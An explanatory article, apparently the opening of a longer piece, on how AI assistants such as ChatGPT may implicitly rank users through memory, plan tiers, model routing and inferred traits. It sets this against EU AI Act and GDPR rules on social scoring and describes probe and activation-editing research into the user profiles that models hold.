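# Implicit ranking of users by AI assistants and the risk of social scoring

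## How an assistant can treat two users differently

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is built around a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, each time computing which piece is likely to come next given all the text before it. The company adds standing instructions, stored notes about the user, safety filters and a billing system. Two people who ask for the same thing can therefore get different answers, often without anyone at the company having decided that they should.

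Differences in how an assistant treats users can form an implicit ranking, a consistent ordering from better served to worse served that no one specified as a rule. Social scoring is an older idea and doesn't require a language model. An authority or company evaluates people over time by their behaviour or personal traits, then treats some of them unfavourably, either without justification or in a matter unrelated to what they did (the law adds other conditions). The worry is that an implicit ranking could become a social score that nobody intended to build. Judging that risk requires knowing where the differences in treatment come from and which of them do harm.

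*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) describes personalisation as a change in how a language model calculates the probability of each next word. In an ordinary model, that probability depends on the preceding words, p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎). In a personalised model, it also depends on the user, p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎, Uᵢ), where Uᵢ stands for user number i. The formula doesn't specify how information about the user reaches the model, which can happen in at least six ways in a working product.

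### One request, two users

Hanna and Joel, two invented users, both have a headache and ask ChatGPT how much ibuprofen they can take. Hanna pays for the Plus plan, has memory switched on and has connected her Gmail account. Two months ago she mentioned in a chat that she was four months pregnant. Joel has a free account and has told ChatGPT very little about himself.

If the two users' messages are identical, nothing in the text distinguishes them, but real messages seldom are. Joel may misspell ibuprofen, write in a regional dialect, or mention that he is on a building site until six. Each of these can act as a proxy, a feature that stands in for a trait he has not disclosed, such as his schooling or income. Kirk and colleagues distinguish explicit signals, such as a stated preference or an uploaded document, from implicit ones, such as conversational cues and habits of phrasing. They expect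 profiling to be more likely where a system learns traits implicitly. A trait can affect the words the system generates even if the system never writes it down.

The company's instructions come next. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the work. Each instruction has a level of authority, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* rank from strongest to weakest as Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Users and developers cannot override the top two levels, but much of the rest consists of defaults. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a hard rule covers requests for help with a bomb, while a user who asks for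 a comic insult should generally get one despite a default against abuse. OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions line by line and concluded in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that the hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged.

Hanna and Joel fall under the same Model Spec, but the model may treat them differently. If Joel uses the model through a pharmacy chain's app, it also receives the pharmacy's instructions. If OpenAI treats his account as a teenager's, extra principles for ages 13 to 17 apply. Context alone can override a guideline, so Hanna's history may change a default that still applies to Joel. However, KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a preference the model has only inferred must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. These rules describe intended behaviour,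 and OpenAI writes that its models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

The two requests differ mainly because of stored memory. A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Bryson (2026) explains in *A Diary It Rereads Every Time* that nearly everything that looks like memory is text that the surrounding software resends, summarises, searches or stores. Before Hanna's question reaches the model, the software may add a line before it noting that she is pregnant, and the model processes the note and the question as one text. In practice, much of the Uᵢ in the formula is text added in this way.

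*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) divides this process into three stages. The system extracts lasting attributes from past conversations, selects the ones relevant to the new request, and works them into the answer. All three stages must work for Hanna's answer to reflect her pregnancy. If the system never recorded it, or recorded it but did not connect it with ibuprofen, she gets the answer meant for Joel. A system can also record something false about a user. In the paper's examples, one system concludes from a single translation request that a user "is learning French", and another credits a user with five years in marketing because a fictional cover letter mentioned them. Similarly, if Joel asked one question about morning sickness on his sister's behalf, the system could record that he is pregnant.

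Payment affects how much an assistant remembers about a user. When ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past chats in April 2025, only paying accounts got the feature at first (Willison, *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, 2025). Later personalisation enhancements also started with the paid Plus and Pro plans (Axios, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, 2026).

ChatGPT's memory could include Hanna's pregnancy even if she never mentioned it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that memory can use, depending on the plan and region, so an email from her clinic could reveal it. Remembered details can also change the query that ChatGPT sends to a search engine, so two users may get answers based on different web pages.

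Safety software can also cause an assistant to treat two users differently. A classifier is a program that sorts messages or accounts into categories, such as "ordinary" and "needs checking". OpenAI runs real-time checks and monitoring on GPT-5.6 and warns that these safeguards can occasionally affect legitimate requests. Its protections against misuse can also temporarily restrict an account. Suppose Joel wrote last week that he wanted to harm himself. If he now asks how much of a painkiller he can take, the question has a different meaning than it would without that message. OpenAI makes limited use of context in rare, high-risk situations even when a user has turned memory off. Few people would object to using Joel's earlier message this way, but they might if it was dialogue for a short story.

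Finally, two users' questions may go to different models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, in early December 2026 free accounts and the Go plan get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model of its family. Plus subscribers can use GPT-6 and choose how long it reasons, and Pro subscribers can also use the larger GPT-6 Pro. Hanna and Joel therefore send the same question to different models. When Hanna uses up her allowance, ChatGPT may continue with another model. If she worked in a company workspace, an administrator might control the choice, and OpenAI could still switch models automatically for safety. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its coding assistant, Copilot, whose automatic mode picks a model based on the complexity of the request and what is available, within the user's plan and policies.

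Even an assistant's tone can depend on the user's plan. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for free, Go and signed-out users. Plus and Pro subscribers got the change only in the model they use after reaching their message limit, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

### Why identical answers are not the standard

A fair assistant should sometimes give two users different answers to the same question, as the ibuprofen example shows. Hanna is now about six months pregnant, and the US Food and Drug Administration advises against ibuprofen from about the twentieth week of pregnancy because it can harm the fetus's kidneys. The assistant should give Joel the dose on the packet and tell Hanna not to take the drug unless her doctor advises it. If it had her pregnancy on record and still gave her Joel's answer, it would serve her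 badly.

A single answer might cover both users by stating the dose and then listing everyone to whom it does not apply, but the list is long and each reader has to find the line that matters. Package leaflets work this way, and the approach is sensible when the assistant has no information about the user. Kirk and colleagues count medical history among the things that make a personalised answer more useful, along with a client's jurisdiction in legal questions and tolerance for risk in financial ones.

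Equal treatment therefore requires the answer to serve each person's request equally well, though the wording can differ as much as it needs to. Any difference should rest on a fact that bears on the question, and it is easy to neglect whether that fact is true. KIberblick reports that OpenAI, in the Spec, wants its models to distinguish what a user has said from what the model has concluded, and to disclose the assumption or ask when the matter is sensitive or unclear. A one-line question would settle the case of Joel and his sister's morning sickness.

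### Five notions that are easy to confuse

Suppose Joel asks for the answer in plain words and gets three short sentences where Hanna got a long paragraph. This adaptation serves Joel because he asked for it and the shorter answer leaves out nothing he needed. Another example, from OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, is suggesting lunch based on a remembered liking for Thai food. Adaptation can also go beyond style. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the product should take a middle position by default and that users should be able to push it a long way, towards "super woke" or towards conservative. Kirk and colleagues expressly decline to assume that people would endorse such tailoring on reflection, particularly where the system works from implicit signals.

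Now suppose Joel made no such request, and the short version leaves out the maximum daily dose. That is a disparity, a measured difference in accuracy, refusals, tone, price or access between users who made the same request. One bad answer is not enough to establish a disparity, because the model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same user can ask twice and get two different replies. Let Q(u, k) be how well the answers serve user u on task k, averaged over many repetitions. There is a disparity on task k if Q(Hanna, k) and Q(Joel, k) differ.

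An implicit ranking exists only if Joel gets worse answers than Hanna on the ibuprofen question, his tenancy agreement, a spreadsheet formula and most other things the two might ask about, without any rule requiring it. In the notation, Q(Hanna, k) exceeds Q(Joel, k) for nearly every k. If he gets worse answers on medicine but better ones on spreadsheets, these are two separate disparities and do not amount to a ranking.

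Companies create some rankings of users deliberately. Joel's question goes to GPT-5.6 Luna because of how OpenAI set up its plans. This is an access tier, a level of capability or restriction that a company assigns by identity, age, payment, region or conduct. Joel may well get weaker answers across the board, but the rule is explicit. Tiers can also depend on approval, like the two levels of access to security tools, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, that OpenAI announced for approved defenders in its *Changelog* in August 2026.

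Suppose Joel once asked a string of questions about breaking into Wi-Fi networks, and a classifier marked his account. Stricter checks on his later security questions would be an access tier based on conduct, and perhaps a reasonable one. The mark would work as a social score if it also made his medical answers more guarded, or led an agent booking flats for him to present him as a risk, because a judgement about his past behaviour would then disadvantage him in unrelated matters. When many separate inferences and rules add up to this effect, it is emergent social scoring, even if no one has computed a number.

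Five questions help to tell these cases apart.

| | Is anyone worse off? | Same order across tasks? | Does it last? | Does it carry into unrelated matters? | Can the user see and contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation that serves the user | No | No order | As long as the user wants | No | Yes, the user can change or stop it |
| Disparity | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Rarely, without a comparison |
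| Implicit ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, since it spans tasks | Rarely, as no written rule exists |
| Access tier | Usually, on the lower tier | Yes, within what the tier covers | Until the status changes | Not by design | Often, if the company publishes the rule |
| Social score | Yes | Usually | Yes, it builds on past conduct or traits | Yes, or it lacks justification | Often not, but a visible score still counts |

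The answers are less clear in practice than in a table. For example, the first question is hard to answer for the October update, because Joel got less flattery than Hanna but was not clearly worse off for it. A difference in tone counts as a harm only if there is an argument about what the user loses.

A switch to a weaker model ends when the allowance resets, but an assistant can keep using a stored fact after it stops being true. If it has a note that Hanna is pregnant, it could go on steering her away from ibuprofen long after the pregnancy ends. OpenAI lists staleness in its revised Spec among the risks a model should weigh before using context, and asks that models not treat a one-off request as a standing preference.

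The question about unrelated matters is perhaps the most useful, because the same fact can be relevant in one conversation and irrelevant in the next. Hanna's pregnancy is relevant to an answer about ibuprofen but does not belong in a draft email to her colleagues. KIberblick takes the email example from the Spec, where OpenAI uses the term "contextual integrity" for the principle that information suited to one setting may be out of place in another. A less noticeable failure would be salary advice that becomes more cautious because the system has stored her pregnancy. The advice would disclose nothing, and Hanna would have no reason to suspect it.

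Whether Hanna could find out depends on the controls. ChatGPT offers a summary of what it remembers, and sometimes a list of sources below an answer, and she can correct or delete entries. OpenAI cautions that the summary may omit details and that the list may not show every factor behind a response. Choosing "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to a fact but does not delete the original chat or email. The Spec sets a higher standard, under which users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. Hanna can make a rough check by asking the question again in a temporary chat in its unpersonalised mode. The new answer will not use her memories or custom instructions, but it may still depend on her plan, and it does not show what Joel would have got.

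## What counts as social scoring

Suppose Joel's old questions about Wi-Fi networks did make the answers to his medical questions more guarded. People who call the mark on his account a social score are usually comparing it to China's system, in which the state supposedly gives every citizen a single number.

Chinese courts, ministries and cities have run many separate schemes under the name "social credit system" since the State Council, China's central government, published a plan for one in 2014. There is no single national score for each person. Much of the system concerns companies, whose licences, tax records and violations go into shared files. For individuals, the most serious consequences come from a court blacklist of people who have not complied with a judgment, typically by failing to pay a debt the court believes they can pay. They generally cannot buy plane tickets or seats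 on high-speed trains until they comply.

Some Chinese cities have experimented with points. Rongcheng started its residents at 1,000, deducted points for traffic offences and added them for volunteering. These local scores have mostly led to small perks. China's court blacklist doesn't use points, but it restricts a person's travel over an unpaid debt, which is closer to what critics of social scoring object to.

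Companies score people too. Zhima Credit, a Chinese service from the payments company Ant Group, gave users a score between 350 and 950, and those with high scores could rent a bicycle without a deposit. In the United States, lenders use FICO scores, which are based on credit history, to predict whether borrowers will repay. Less familiar firms sell scores that shops use to predict which customers abuse the returns policy, or that websites use to estimate which accounts are fraudulent, and customers often never learn that these scores exist.

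A low FICO score and a travel ban for debtors both leave someone worse off because of past conduct. Few people want to outlaw every such practice, so a legal definition of social scoring has to separate the acceptable ones from the rest.

### The European definition

The EU's AI Act, a regulation of 2024, prohibits social scoring in Article 5(1)(c). The most detailed official reading is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines do not bind anyone, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. The provision applies when all of these conditions hold:

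1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system is for evaluating or classifying people, singly or in groups.
3. The evaluation or classification extends over a certain period of time.
4. It relies on people's social behaviour, or on personal or personality characteristics, whether known, inferred or predicted.
5. The resulting social score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment, and that treatment either (i) occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or (ii) is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

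The five-part division follows *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der foretager social bedømmelse* (2025), guidance from Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen). The Commission groups the same material into three conditions.

The Danish agency illustrates the ban with an invented landlord, a company whose AI system collects social media posts, profiles from data brokers and records of who comes and goes late at night. The system uses these to give every tenant and applicant a "social behaviour score" between 1 and 100, which it keeps updating. Its indicators include frequent posts about parties and knowing people with low scores. The system automatically rejects applicants who score badly. Tenants with bad scores lose access to the party room and, at certain hours, the laundry, and the landlord watches them more closely. This landlord breaks the law, and the agency then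 changes the facts to show what would make the system lawful under this particular ban.

**Evaluation or classification.** The European Commission accepts a number, a ranking or a label as a score, so sorting applicants into "reliable" and "check further" could be enough. Classification is broader than evaluation because it includes grouping people by age or height, which involves no judgement about them. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen would not regard a system as evaluating or classifying anyone if it only gathered information and left an employee to assess it. Scores for companies are generally outside the ban, unless they add up the behaviour of individuals, such as a firm's employees, and directly affect them. Passengers' ratings of a driver are also outside it, unless an AI system combines them with other information to evaluate the driver.

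The two authorities differ slightly on what counts as **a period of time**. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen would let the landlord assess each applicant once, on information that nobody updates afterwards, because that is a single event. The European Commission looks at how far back the data goes. It excludes a one-off rating based on data from one very specific context, but warns against reading the condition in a way that lets companies avoid the ban. If the landlord assessed each applicant once using five years of their social media posts, the Danish example suggests that this would be lawful, while the Commission's wording suggests that the condition would be met. The difference matters for any system that bases a quick decision on information stored over several years.

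**Behaviour or traits.** This condition is broad, and Digitaliseringsstyrelsen expects most AI systems that assess people to meet it. Social behaviour includes paying debts, volunteering and obeying traffic rules. Personal characteristics include income, health, address, interests and type of car, and they count whether they are known, inferred or predicted. A known characteristic is one that somebody supplied to the system, and it can usually be verified. An inferred one comes from other information, as when a system concludes from a translation request that a user is learning French. A predicted one is an estimate from patterns and may be wrong. The European Commission notes that the type of data can affect how accurate and fair a score is, particularly where the processing is opaque.

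The ban applies only if the score causes someone to be treated worse, though the score need not be the only cause. It can still apply when a human makes the final decision, if the AI's output played a sufficiently important part in it. It can also apply when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. The European Commission defines unfavourable treatment as treating someone less well than others, such as by singling them out for extra inspections, even if no particular harm follows. Detrimental treatment requires harm. Rewarding some people can count as unfavourable treatment of everyone else, and the people who lose out need not belong to a group that discrimination law protects.

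The ban can apply even if nobody set out to build a social score. The European Commission asks whether the system is "intended or used" for evaluating people, so a company that uses a harmless tool for that purpose can break the law whatever the developer intended. The system only has to be capable of causing the harm, because the ban covers selling a system as well as using it.

There is still some room for disagreement about intent. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, summarises the condition as requiring that the system "is intended to evaluate or classify" people. On this narrower reading, a ranking that nobody planned would be harder to prohibit. Under the Commission's wording, actual use is enough, but someone must still be using the system to evaluate people. Whether scattered inferences inside an assistant amount to such use is a separate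 question.

### Which data is related, and which treatment is proportionate

The last condition usually determines whether a score is lawful or prohibited. In several of the European Commission's examples, scoring is lawful for one organisation but prohibited for another in the same line of business.

| Who does the scoring | Prohibited | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Refuses life insurance or raises its price because of bank spending data that has nothing to do with eligibility | Raises a car premium because a device in the car recorded speeding, in proportion to the added risk |
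| Lender or credit agency | Decides who gets a housing loan from unrelated personal characteristics | Scores borrowers on income, expenses and other financial circumstances, in line with consumer law |
| Welfare agency | Estimates the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social platforms | Estimates the risk of fraud from lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit |

The life insurer is the hardest of these cases. A customer's spending may well predict how long they will live, for example if they buy a lot of cigarettes. But if data counted as related to a decision whenever it improved the prediction, the ban would exclude very little, because almost any fact about a person correlates with something. The Commission avoids the problem in its example by stipulating that the spending data is unrelated. Elsewhere it asks whether the data has an "apparent connection"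 with the purpose of the evaluation and mentions people's reasonable expectations, which suggests that correlation alone is not enough. A customer who pays for groceries by card probably doesn't expect their life insurer to analyse the receipts.

For credit, legislators have already answered much of the question. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances. It forbids them to use special categories of data, such as health or religion, or to obtain information from social networks. A lender that follows these rules has a good argument that its score is lawful. Most services have no equivalent list of permitted data, and none exists for a chatbot's answers.

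Targeted advertising is usually lawful as well. The European Commission leaves it outside the ban if it relies on relevant data, such as a user's preferences, complies with consumer, data protection and digital services law, and does not treat people disproportionately badly. A shop does not breach the ban by showing Joel an advertisement for work boots because he searched for them. The Commission gives exploitative and unfair differential pricing as an example of treatment that could fall under the ban, so the shop could breach it if it also charged Joel more because his profile suggested that he needed the boots urgently.

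The Commission also permits a shopping platform to offer faster refunds to customers who buy a lot and return little. This is consistent with its view that rewarding some people can be unfavourable treatment of others, because the conduct and the reward both concern shopping and everyone else keeps the standard returns process. The practice would be much harder to defend if the platform made ordinary returns slower for customers with low scores, or passed the scores to a landlord.

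Treatment can be too harsh even when the data behind it is relevant. In one of the European Commission's prohibited examples, a municipality rates its residents' trustworthiness and withdraws public benefits from those with low scores, partly because they returned library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day. In another, an agency removes children from their families after minor lapses such as missed doctor's appointments. Judging proportionality means comparing the seriousness of the conduct with the severity of the consequence. The Commission offers no scale and expects authorities to judge case by case.

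Some systems fail on both counts. The Commission describes a tax authority that assigns recipients of child benefit to fraud categories using criteria such as low income and dual nationality, then stops payments and demands the money back. It models the example on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities pursuing supposed fraud drove many families into severe financial hardship.

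One of the permitted examples is unconvincing. The European Commission allows authorities to use data on how people behaved in a refugee camp for decisions about their resettlement or employment, because it considers the data relevant. The link between following camp rules and being suited to a job is not obvious. If such a loose connection counts as relevant, many other uses of data could too.

The Danish landlord has a simpler way to comply. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen would allow the company to score tenants for access to the party room based on noise complaints, damage to the furniture and reports from the cleaners. The system would still evaluate tenants' behaviour over time and deny some of them access, but the data would concern how they had treated the room, and the only consequence would be that they could not borrow it.

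Private companies are covered just as public bodies are, as the landlord and insurer examples show. If an authority investigates, the company has to show that its practice is legitimate. According to the European Commission, this includes explaining how the system works, what types of data it uses and where that data comes from, and justifying any worse treatment.

### Automated decisions under data protection law

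A score can be harmful without meeting all the conditions of Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers some of these cases. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

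This rule applies to a single decision as much as to a long record, and the data need not come from an unrelated context. But the effect must be significant. Refusing someone a loan qualifies, while a slightly less helpful answer to a question probably does not.

The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Its software estimated how likely a person was to repay a loan from the past behavior of people with similar characteristics. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA said that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. If that were right, applicants would have little protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would not be responsible for the decision.

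In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected this argument. It held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. An agency can therefore be subject to Article 22 even when another organisation makes the final decision, though the ruling does not make credit scoring unlawful. The European Commission relies on the ruling in its guidelines on social scoring to show that a credit score is a form of profiling and to support the view that one organisation can produce a score while another acts on it.

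In a later case, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Court held that people are entitled to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, including the procedures and principles behind a score.

The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation resembles the unrelated-context test. An organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not then use it for an incompatible one. The Future of Privacy Forum connects this principle with a Dutch case about the FSV, a system in which the tax administration recorded signs of possible fraud from its own files, other authorities and third parties. The Dutch data protection authority found that this processing had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose. The case did not involve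 the AI Act, but it shows that regulators could act against this sort of record-keeping without a specific ban on social scoring.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

The ban on social scoring has applied since 2 February 2025, but the Act's rules on supervision and fines did not apply until 2 August of that year. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, it is the lower of the two. The ban applies regardless of intent, but when setting a fine, authorities consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently.

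When the Future of Privacy Forum published its analysis, no authority had announced any action over social scoring. This could mean that companies are complying, or that the conditions are so narrow that few practices meet them all. Authorities may also have done little investigating, since people rarely complain about a score they never see.

In June 2026 the European Parliament postponed important parts of the Act, according to Computerworld's *EU udskyder vigtige AI-deadlines efter pres* (2026). Dansk Standard's *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the package, the Digital Omnibus, has been approved. It mainly delays the duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI used for credit scoring, until December 2027 or later. It leaves in place the ban on social scoring, which had already been in force for more than a year. The delay may still affect social scoring indirectly.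 The European Commission suggests that meeting the high-risk requirements, such as human oversight and risk management, can help keep a system from becoming prohibited social scoring, and companies now have longer to meet them.

Denmark was relatively quick to organise supervision of the EU AI Act's ban on social scoring. An act of the Danish parliament, *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens*, gives this task to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, which also supervises the bans on manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, the untargeted scraping of facial images, and emotion recognition at work and in education. Supervision of other parts of the AI Act was less settled. *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026) reports that in August 2026 the EU had new enforcement powers, but Denmark had not yet named a national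 supervisor for rules such as the duty to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot.

The Danish agency Digitaliseringsstyrelsen reported in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections of prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*). This is not evidence for or against social scoring in Denmark. A telemarketing company might equally use AI to analyse its employees' emotions or to manipulate customers, and the agency enforces separate bans on both. It is unclear whether the agency examined social scoring and, if so, what it found.

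### What US law offers instead

The United States has no federal ban on social scoring, but several laws regulate particular uses of information about people. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers reports that companies use to decide on credit, insurance, employment or housing. A company that turns someone down because of such a report must tell them, and they can dispute errors in the report. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending and entitles rejected applicants to know why. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A score used for something else, such as deciding whose refund to delay, may fall outside the credit laws.

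Texas has come closest to the European rule. A state law in force since January 2026 uses much of the language of Article 5(1)(c), including its references to known, inferred and predicted characteristics and to treatment in an unrelated context. But it applies only to government bodies, and only where they intend to assign a social score or something similar. A private landlord in Texas could run the Danish agency's hypothetical system without breaking that provision, though housing and credit reporting laws might still apply.

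## What assistants infer about users and what they store

Joel has told ChatGPT very little about himself, but the system may still have a profile of him. While the model processes his question, its internal activity can include a guess about his age or schooling. That guess normally disappears when the conversation ends, but notes that the software saves to memory can last for years.

### Guessing traits from wording and topic

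A language model learns by predicting text, and people differ in what they write about and how they phrase it. Knowing that a teenager wrote a message makes its next words easier to predict. Training therefore rewards a model for picking up clues about writers, even if nobody has labelled the text with their ages.

Dialect is the classic example of a cue from which models infer things about a writer. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave several language models texts in African American English and standard American English, some matched in meaning, and had the models choose adjectives for the writer. The texts did not mention race. The models linked African American English with harsher adjectives, such as "lazy", although some of them chose favourable ones when asked openly about Black people. Dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions about jobs and criminal trials.

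A topic can reveal something too, because different groups of people ask about different things. Suppose that one user in ten is over 60, and that 4 per cent of the over-60s ask about pensions in a given week, against 1 per cent of everyone else (the numbers are invented). Among the people who ask, the odds of being over 60 are

1/9 × 4/1 = 4/9,

which is a probability of about 31 per cent. One question has tripled the probability, but "under 60" is still the better guess. A clue can therefore be informative in a statistical sense and still leave a model mostly wrong about individuals.

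Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, tested how well a model can infer a user's traits from a single conversation. They gave Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, real conversations from users who had reported their own age, gender, education and other traits. They compared its guesses with a simple rule that always names the largest group. Kimi beat the rule in only two of seven categories, scoring 58.6 against 49.8 on gender and 70.4 against 58.9 on English proficiency (the scores are roughly the percentage of correct guesses). On education it scored 33.0, no better than guessing at random among the three groups, while the rule scored 59.7. Kimi guessed "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often.

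In earlier research, language models did better with social media posts, guessing people's traits from them nearly as well as humans did. A person's posts probably reveal more than one conversation does. Months of chats with an assistant may also reveal more, so the poor results for single conversations don't show that a long history would be equally uninformative.

Neplenbroek and colleagues also found that the topic of an earlier conversation predicted a model's later advice better than the user's demographic group did, and that average differences between groups were small. In one example, the salary a model recommended depended on whether the user had previously discussed job hunting or travel. This can affect Joel even if the model never infers his social class. If working-class users raise certain topics more often, and those topics change the advice, the topics act as a proxy for class.

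Some products give the model the user's identity. Claude Code, a coding assistant from the AI company Anthropic, includes the user's account e-mail address in the text that the model processes. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave one of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulated accounts for famous people and asked it what it knew about the user. When the account included a name and a professional background, the model recalled specific public achievements for 61 to 71 per cent of them, sometimes adding that the user might only share the name. Recognising the user changed the behaviour of Anthropic's models slightly on average, and their written reasoning rarely mentioned it. Hanna and Joel are not famous, so the model would not recall anything like this from their names, but a memory file with their names and jobs could give it much of the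 same information.

### Reading a profile from a model's internal activity

A model may carry information that it does not give when someone asks for it. As it processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict a user's trait from those numbers. For each possible answer k, a linear probe computes a score

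sₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ,

where h is the list of activations and the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ come from training on labelled conversations. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction.

In 2024 researchers used such probes to build a prototype dashboard that showed users a chatbot's apparent guesses about them and let them change those guesses. The probes predicted age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, with more than 90% accuracy. This looked like strong evidence that the chatbot had built an internal profile of its user.

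Garg (2026), an independent researcher, disputes that reading in *How High Is 0.6?*. Garg trained an ordinary classifier on the words and word fragments in the same collection of conversations, without using a language model, and it did about as well as the probes.

| Trait | Accuracy by chance | Probes on the model's activations | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 96–98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 91–94% | 92% |
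| Education | 33% | 93–96% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 95–97% | 96% |

The conversations explain much of this. Two language models had written them while playing users with an assigned trait, and a model playing a teenager presumably leaves plenty of clues. Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the remaining gap it closes:

U = (P − F) / (1 − F).

P is the probe's accuracy and F, the floor, is the accuracy from wording alone. The better of the two gender probes closes only about a quarter of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy, and both education probes fall below the floor. This does not prove that the model lacks a profile of its user, because when wording alone gives 97 per cent accuracy, a probe has almost no room to show that the model has computed anything more.

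Real conversations reveal less about users. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on two smaller models, and the results were better than guessing but still poor. The best scores were around 40 out of 100 for classifying users among all the groups and around 70 for distinguishing between two groups of equal size. English proficiency was the easiest trait to detect.

### What happens when researchers change the profile

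Even an accurate probe cannot show that a model uses the information, because activations may contain facts that do not affect the answer. A better test is to change the profile inside the model and see whether its output changes.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters would report about a user, whether or not it was true. After each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes, such as gender, income and whether the user meant well, and recorded the probability it gave each option. They varied the order of the options so that a preference for answer A would not distort the result.

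Next they compressed the model's activations h into a list of 128 numbers, v = Ah. They then took a second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation, and added the compressed profile to its activations:

h′ = h + Bv.

They adjusted A and B until the second copy's answers to the questions about the user were much like the first copy's. If the second copy's output then describes the user as probably a man with a middle income, that information must have come from those 128 numbers, because the second copy received nothing else from the conversation.

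To change the model's inference about a user from man to woman, Holmov and colleagues took the average profile of users the model had classed as women, subtracted the average for men, and added the difference to the activations. Across all the attributes tested, such edits flipped 78 per cent of the answers in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 13 per cent for random changes of the same size. Edits to the activations without the learned compression flipped only 21 per cent.

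In the same model, the edits also flipped answers about attributes that the researchers had not targeted, on average 37 per cent of the time. Editing a user's inferred gender might therefore also change the inferred income or political views, which would make it hard to tell which trait caused a change in an answer. The edits also affected responses outside the quiz. Lowering a user's inferred income, for example, made travel recommendations cheaper, and changing the inferred intent affected how often Llama refused harmful requests.

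In many experiments on user profiles, the user states the trait at the start of a message, for instance by mentioning that she is a woman. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on messages like these, and the probes scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar messages. On natural conversations, the same probes scored only about 0.4 at predicting the model's own view of the user, while probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7. A model may therefore represent a stated trait differently from one it has inferred during a conversation. Joel rarely states his traits, so the results of experiments with stated traits may reveal little about his case.

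When the researchers averaged the profiles, they found a default user who was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-meaning. The models were highly confident only about the good intentions. The default probably reflects the averaged conversations, many of which came from a public collection of real chats, so it may not match what the models would infer without any context. But Kimi also overestimated the number of men in a different set of conversations. A model may need several clues before it changes its guess about a user unlike the default, so it could be wrong about her for longer.

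Researchers are also developing more flexible tools than a separate probe for each trait. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trained decoder can accurately reveal latent user attributes. Garg's objection still matters for such tools, since a decoder should find more than the wording already shows.

### Trust in different personas

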